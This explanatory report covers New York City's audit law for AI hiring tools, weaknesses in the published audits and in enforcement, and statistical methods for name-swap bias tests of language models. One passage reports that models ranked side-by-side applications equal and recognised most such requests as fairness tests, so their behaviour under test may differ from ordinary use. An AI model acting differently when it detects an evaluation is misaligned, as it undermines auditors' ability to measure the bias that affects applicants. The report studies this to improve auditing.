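The city lets auditors leave out any category with less than 2 percent of the data, which weakens the combined comparison of race and sex. A racial group with 3 percent of the data has its own ratio, but if it is half men and half women, each half has 1.5 percent and can be omitted. Like the exemption in the Uniform Guidelines, the exclusion depends on a category's share of the data, not the number of people in it. In data on all of pymetrics' applicants, an auditor could leave out a category of more than 60,000 people.

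Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. The New York Civil Liberties Union objects that one employer may interview anyone who scores above five while another considers only scores of nine or more. Bommasani and colleagues note that New York City's own example calculation appears to merge all the data, regardless of position or employer. If an auditor had pooled pymetrics' applications this way, the ratio for Black applicants would have been 0.90, and the audit would not have shown separate results for any of the 82 positions.

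Auditors can use test data when there is too little real data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules also leave them other choices, including how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### What the published audits contain

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers, as a job seeker might, in October and November 2023. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

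No one can tell how many of the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether any of these conditions applies, so two companies can use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because the absence of a report could mean that an employer is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that the law does not apply.

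The two main studies of published audits seem to conflict on how common low ratios are. Wright and colleagues found that 9 of 386 ratios (2.3 percent) were below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.80.

Much of the difference could arise because one study counted ratios and the other counted audits. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combined categories. If each ratio had an independent 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.80, about 42 percent of audits would contain at least one ratio below that threshold. This is only an illustration, because ratios in a real audit are not independent and the later study covered more audits.

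Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance, since each audit compares many categories with the one with the highest rate and the law does not require a significance test. Gerchick and colleagues found no low ratios in comparisons by sex alone. When they looked at each audit's comparisons separately, 41 percent of those with a low ratio showed a non-White group selected at less than four-fifths of a White group's rate. The rest had no clear pattern, which is what chance would tend to produce.

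Low ratios may also be missing because employers chose not to publish them. Wright and colleagues found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.80 for two groups, although the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Some thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule. Employers have a reason to hide a bad result, because the city fines them at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio could help a plaintiff win much more.

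The audits that did appear had other problems:

- In 54 percent, at least one ratio was above 1.00, which is impossible if the denominator is the highest rate. Auditors disagreed about which categories could serve as the reference group.
- Wright and colleagues found that 20 percent of ratios were missing under the 2 percent exclusion, mostly for Indigenous groups.
- About 16 percent of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats people.
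- JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to share some of the same underlying results. A reader could not tell how much of the data came from each employer.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) report similar difficulties in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. The problems they met while building software to automate these audits include data requirements, impact ratios and data reliability.

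### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in some audits it was unknown for a large majority of applicants. Auditors report the number of these applicants but leave them out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

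s ÷ (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Both limits assume that everyone of unknown race belongs to the group. The lower limit assumes that they were all rejected, and the upper limit that they were all selected. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants, the highest selection rate of any group is 50 percent, and the race of another 50 applicants is unknown. The published ratio is 0.90, but the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 30 to 63 percent, and the ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

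If all applicants of unknown race belonged to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent. Because of the missing data, neither figure shows how many tools actually had a low ratio.

Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many applicants of unknown race the tool selected, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. Suppose the tool in the example selected 25 of the 50. In the worst case for Black applicants, all 25 rejected applicants were Black and none of the 25 selected were. The Black selection rate would then be 45 out of 125, or 36 percent, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.72.

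### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called this enforcement ineffective after reviewing the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. When the department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, it found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

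According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly posted. Their employer, DCI, sells audits under the law and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The companies in the review had already published something, so the review could not show how many others should have.

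The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to review published audits more closely. But, citing limited resources, it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Complaints are likely to remain rare because job seekers usually don't know which software an employer uses or how much weight the employer gives it.

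Stricter enforcement would produce more and better audits, but this law still would not allow the department to penalise an employer for a low ratio. The city has since ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, under the New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026).

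## What controlled tests of models show

Hiring records alone cannot show whether a low impact ratio comes from how the software treats a group or from differences between the applicants. A controlled test can help separate the two. The tester submits the same application twice, changing only the name to suggest a Black applicant in one version and a White applicant in the other. This makes the two groups' base rates equal, so any consistent gap must come from the name.

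The method comes from field experiments on employers. In a study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements with fictitious résumés that had randomly assigned names. According to *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026), which reanalyses the data, employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names, which gives a ratio of 0.67.

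Researchers now run similar tests on AI models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used four pairs of fictitious candidates for each real job posting in its sample. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender.

### What the ratio leaves out

The impact ratio uses only the total selected from each group, so it doesn't show which résumés the model treated differently. Suppose a tester submits each of 100 résumés twice to two models, once with a White-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding name.

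| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions selected | 38 | 20 |
| Only the White-named version selected | 12 | 30 |
| Only the Black-named version selected | 1 | 19 |
| Neither version selected | 49 | 31 |
| Impact ratio | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| p-value, ordinary z-test | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| p-value, McNemar's test | 0.003 | 0.15 |

Both models select 50 White-named and 39 Black-named résumés. But model A rarely decides differently on the two versions of a résumé, and when it does, it nearly always rejects the Black-named one. Model B decides differently on almost half of the résumés, sometimes rejecting the Black-named version and sometimes the White-named one, as a model with partly random answers would.

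McNemar's test detects the difference. It uses only the résumés whose two versions got different results, and calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. For model A, these résumés split 12 to 1. The chance of a split at least that uneven in 13 tosses is 0.3 percent.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which compares AI systems that answer questions about videos, gives a formula for the smallest difference that McNemar's test would detect 80 percent of the time:

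smallest difference = 2.8 × √(share of pairs with different results ÷ number of pairs)

With 100 résumés, this is about 10 percentage points for model A and 20 for model B. Ignoring the pairing can increase the sample size required. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares 40 pairs of language models and finds that the usual formula for separate samples requires a median of 2.15 times as many test questions as McNemar's test.

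*Instability Floors* (2026), on fairness tests of clinical AI agents, shows that McNemar's test has almost no power to detect an effect that helps a group in some cases and harms it in as many others. Counting every changed decision would reveal such an effect, but the count also includes random changes. A model that gave every applicant a 50 percent chance of selection would produce different results for half of all pairs without any bias. A tester therefore has to submit some identical applications more than once to measure how often the model's answer changes at random.

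### Six groups and one flag

*AgentFairBench* extends the method to six groups. The researchers wrote 24 profiles of job candidates, 12 of loan applicants and 12 of emergency patients, all without names, ages or other demographic information. They submitted each profile under six names that suggested a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Four models made 7,909 decisions, each with a score.

McNemar's test compares only two versions, so the researchers used a randomization test for all six:

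1. Average each group's scores across all the profiles, and find the gap between the highest and lowest averages.
2. Within each profile, shuffle the six group labels among the six scores, and calculate the gap again.
3. Repeat the shuffling 10,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

If the names make no difference, every way of assigning the six scores to the six groups is equally likely, so the test doesn't need to assume that scores follow a bell curve. It shuffles scores only within a profile, so it compares each candidate only with other versions of the same candidate.

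In an earlier draft of the study, the researchers compared the spread among six groups with the difference between two identical runs and took a ratio of 2.4 as evidence of disparity. They later proved that for scores that follow a bell curve, this ratio averages about 2.25 even without bias, because the highest and lowest of six random scores are usually further apart than two random scores. For the same reason, the four-fifths rule gives more false flags when there are more groups.

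The final study has 34 comparisons, each covering one model, one type of decision and one style of prompt. Four of them, all in hiring, had a significant difference in scores after correction for multiple tests. In those four, the gap between the highest and lowest group averages was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Names suggesting White men had the lowest average each time, the opposite of the pattern in the 2004 experiment.

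Only one of the 34 impact ratios was below 0.80. When the researchers told Anthropic's Sonnet model to decide directly, it selected 50.0 percent of the candidates with white-male-coded names and 64.6 percent of those with black-female-coded names, for a ratio of 0.774. They call this a screening statistic and not a finding of adverse impact, for several reasons:

- They chose the profiles for the test, so the rates do not describe any real group of applicants.
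- The effect is small, and the flag is one result out of 34.
- The rule takes no account of sampling error, so it produces flags easily with so few profiles.

The same comparison also had one of the four significant differences in scores. The researchers treat this as limited support, because both results come from the same profiles.

### How few cases are behind the flag

Each of Sonnet's rates comes from 48 decisions, two for each of 24 profiles. Sonnet selected the white-male versions 24 times and the black-female versions 31 times, a ratio of 0.77. One more selection of a white-male version would have raised the ratio to 25 ÷ 31, or 0.81, and removed the flag.

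Most of the profiles were unlikely to affect the ratio. The researchers designed eight as clearly strong, six as clearly weak and ten as borderline. Their main model, Haiku, selected 99.3 percent of the strong candidates and 0.2 percent of the weak ones. If Sonnet selected all the strong candidates and none of the weak ones, it selected the borderline candidates 8 times out of 20 under white-male names and 15 times out of 20 under black-female names.

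That difference of seven decisions could come from as few as four profiles. Even if all four changed in the same direction, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125. At least six profiles would have to change, all in the same direction, for a significant result. The randomization test gave a p-value of 0.003 for this comparison because it used the scores, which can differ slightly on all 24 profiles. This result is therefore good evidence of a small difference in scores, but not evidence that the underlying impact ratio is below 0.80.

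Chance could easily produce such a flag. If a model selected every strong candidate, rejected every weak one and decided each borderline case by coin toss, the lowest of the six selection rates would be less than 80 percent of the highest about 44 percent of the time. Real models decide many borderline cases consistently, so the actual risk of a chance flag was probably lower.

Running the same profiles again does not add new people. Suppose a tester wants to know how much a name changes the selection rate for candidates in general, and not only for the ones in the test. With n profiles submitted m times each, the standard error is

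SE = √( B/n + W/(n × m) )

B is the variance of the name's effect from one profile to another, and W is the variance between identical runs. More runs shrink only the second term. The table shows two ways to allocate 480 decisions per group when B is 0.0625 and W is 0.20.

| Profiles | Runs of each | Decisions per group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 480 | 5.5 percentage points |
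| 240 | 2 | 480 | 2.6 percentage points |

An ordinary z-test would treat both designs as samples of 480 separate applicants. With 24 profiles, the standard error would still be 5.1 points after a million runs.

Some repetition is still necessary because models can score the same request differently. Haiku gave a different score on about two-thirds of repeated identical requests. For a future study, the researchers recommend 36 profiles with three runs each, which would take about as many requests as 50 profiles with two runs each and give a better estimate of this inconsistency.

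### When the format matters as much as the name

The way a tester presents the applications can also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested this with 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They used 12 profiles from each of *AgentFairBench*'s three fields with a larger set of names, and asked the models to rate applications from 1 to 5, accept or reject them, or rank them four at a time.

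In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or emergency care. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, including a hiring comparison in which models rated applications with Black-sounding names 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale.

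In shortlisting decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points against Black-sounding names, with a 95 percent interval from 0.5 points against them to 0.2 points in their favour. About 56 percent of candidates were shortlisted, so the impact ratio was about 0.996. The standard error was 0.17 points because each profile appeared under every name. Treating the 600 decisions for each racial group as 600 separate applicants would have given a standard error of about 2.9 points. The 0.17-point figure applies only to these 12 profiles, and another set could give a different result.

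Being listed first had a small effect, improving a candidate's rank by 0.11 places out of four, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender on ranking was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so the study shows that position can matter about as much as a name but does not establish that it matters more. A tester who always listed the White-sounding name first could mistake an effect of position for racial bias.

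When models were shown four applications side by side that differed only in the race the name suggested, a hobby or a neighbourhood, they ranked them equal every time. A shortlist test in this format would produce an impact ratio of 1.00 even for a model that favours some names in ordinary use. When asked in an open question what such a request was for, the models described 89 percent of these requests as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2 percent of requests in which the four applications also differed in quality.

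Vohra and Ravikiran also found a mistake in one of their own checks. After one rewording of the instructions, applications with Black-sounding names averaged 0.42 rating points less than those with White-sounding names. But the schedule had assigned the Black-sounding names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the others. This reintroduced the difference in qualifications that paired tests are supposed to remove. When both sets of names appeared on the same applications, the rewording made almost no difference.

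### Shortlists and single decisions

Two studies from 2026 apply the 0.80 threshold to tests of applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to sort applications. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, by Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, describes a method developed mainly at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. AI agents wrote résumés without personal details and then nine altered versions of each. One version described a young woman with a disability who spoke French and Arabic and lived very far from the job. The software ranked 100 candidates for each of five jobs.

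The researchers gave all the candidates the same altered identity and calculated what share of the original top ten stayed in the top ten. The share was between 84 and 92 percent for the nine versions. They divided each share by the figure for the unaltered résumés, which is 100 percent by definition, and all nine versions passed the 0.80 threshold.

This number measures how much the shortlist changes between versions, not an impact ratio. The software ranked each version's 100 résumés only against each other and shortlisted ten, so every version had a selection rate of 10 percent. If the software took 20 points off every woman's score, the women would stay in the same order among themselves and the software would still pass the test. Random changes in the ranking would lower the number even without any bias. Calculating an impact ratio would require ranking candidates from different groups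 together.

Yashwant and colleagues do more to account for uncertainty than most software does. They report bootstrap intervals, use Fisher's exact test and correct for multiple comparisons. Three of the nine versions had p-values below 0.02 before the correction, and none was significant after it. But Fisher's test treats the 100 percent figure as if it came from a sample. They also use McNemar's test for candidates who enter or leave the top ten, but it can never give a significant result there because exactly one candidate enters for each one who leaves. They say their results come from a single run and need repeating before anyone relies on them for legal purposes.

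In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) looks for individual decisions that depended on a protected attribute. The method sets attributes such as sex and race to the advantaged group's values, scores the person again and flags the decision if it changes. Barach tested it on classifiers trained on American income data and COMPAS criminal records, as stand-ins for commercial hiring software.

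| Comparison | Impact ratio | After reversing flagged decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Income data, women and men | 0.078 | 0.449 |
| Income data, non-white and white people | 0.386 | 0.582 |
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 0.645 | 0.703 |

Barach compares these ratios with 0.80 but reports no confidence intervals or significance tests. That matters little here because the test sets were large, at 14,653 and 1,584 people. The published rates give an approximate 95 percent confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.70 for the COMPAS ratio of 0.645.

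Reversing the flagged decisions leaves every ratio below 0.80 because attributes such as education and working hours also differ between the groups. The base rates differ too. In the income data, 30.4 percent of the men and 10.9 percent of the women had high incomes. A classifier can therefore stop using sex directly and still select far fewer women.

### Changing the training data

A 2023 experiment changed the models' training data instead of the applications. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* used records of 2,501 applicants to an American service company. The models learned to predict the company's screening decisions from a questionnaire, interview transcripts or both. The company had passed 60 percent of White applicants, 46 percent of Black applicants and 37 percent of Hispanic applicants.

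The researchers added copies of successful Black and Hispanic applicants, or artificial applicants similar to them, until all three groups had the same success rate in the training data. They then tested the models on real applicants who were not in the training data. The table shows the results for the most accurate model when it selected half of all applicants.

| | Original training data | Equal success rates in training data |
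|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, Black and White applicants | 0.715 | 0.747 |
| Impact ratio, Hispanic and White applicants | 0.611 | 0.649 |
| Accuracy | 70.6% | 69.3% |

The ratios rose by only 0.03 to 0.04, because the model still relied on answers that differed between the groups. Adding further successful minority applicants, until the minority success rate in the training data was 1.4 times the White rate, raised the ratio for all non-White applicants from 0.69 to 0.79. This was still just below the 0.8 threshold, and accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points.

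The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because accuracy here means agreement with the company's past decisions, and the researchers had no data on how well anyone later did the job. The best model that used only interview transcripts lost no accuracy when the success rates were equal, and its ratio for Black applicants rose by 0.03.

### From test profiles to real applicants

A name-change test cannot predict the impact ratio for a real pool of applicants. A model that ignores names can still have a low ratio if the groups' qualifications differ. Other parts of an application, such as a college, a language or a club membership, can also indicate someone's group. Pymetrics' models scored how people played games, so changing a name would not have revealed the disparities in its field data.

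The ratio in a test also depends on the mix of profiles. If *AgentFairBench* had included a different number of strong candidates, Sonnet's ratio could have been different, even if it treated strong, weak and borderline candidates just as described above.

| Strong profiles in the test | White-male versions selected | Black-female versions selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 15 | 0.53 |
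| 8 | 24 | 31 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 48 | 55 | 0.87 |

The name has the same effect on borderline candidates in every row, but the ratio passes in the last one. A tester can therefore make a model pass by adding easy cases. The difference in selection rates also shrinks as the tester adds strong or weak candidates. Reporting the results for borderline candidates separately avoids this problem, provided the tester decides which candidates are borderline before seeing the results.

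Names are also an imperfect signal of race. Ten volunteers rated the names in *AgentFairBench* and identified the intended race every time. But they judged Black-coded names to suggest lower social status in 56 percent of ratings, versus none for White-coded names, and took Hispanic-coded names to be foreign-born in 95 percent. Differences in a model's outputs between names could therefore be a response to class or nationality.

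An employer could make the test more realistic by using its own applications. Suppose 600 White and 400 Black people apply, and a model selects 50 percent of the White applicants and 35 percent of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The employer then submits all 1,000 applications twice, and the model selects 44 percent with White-sounding names and 43 percent with Black-sounding names, a ratio of 0.98. The names therefore explain little of the original gap. The employer would still have to find out what in the applications explains the rest, and whether it is relevant to the job.
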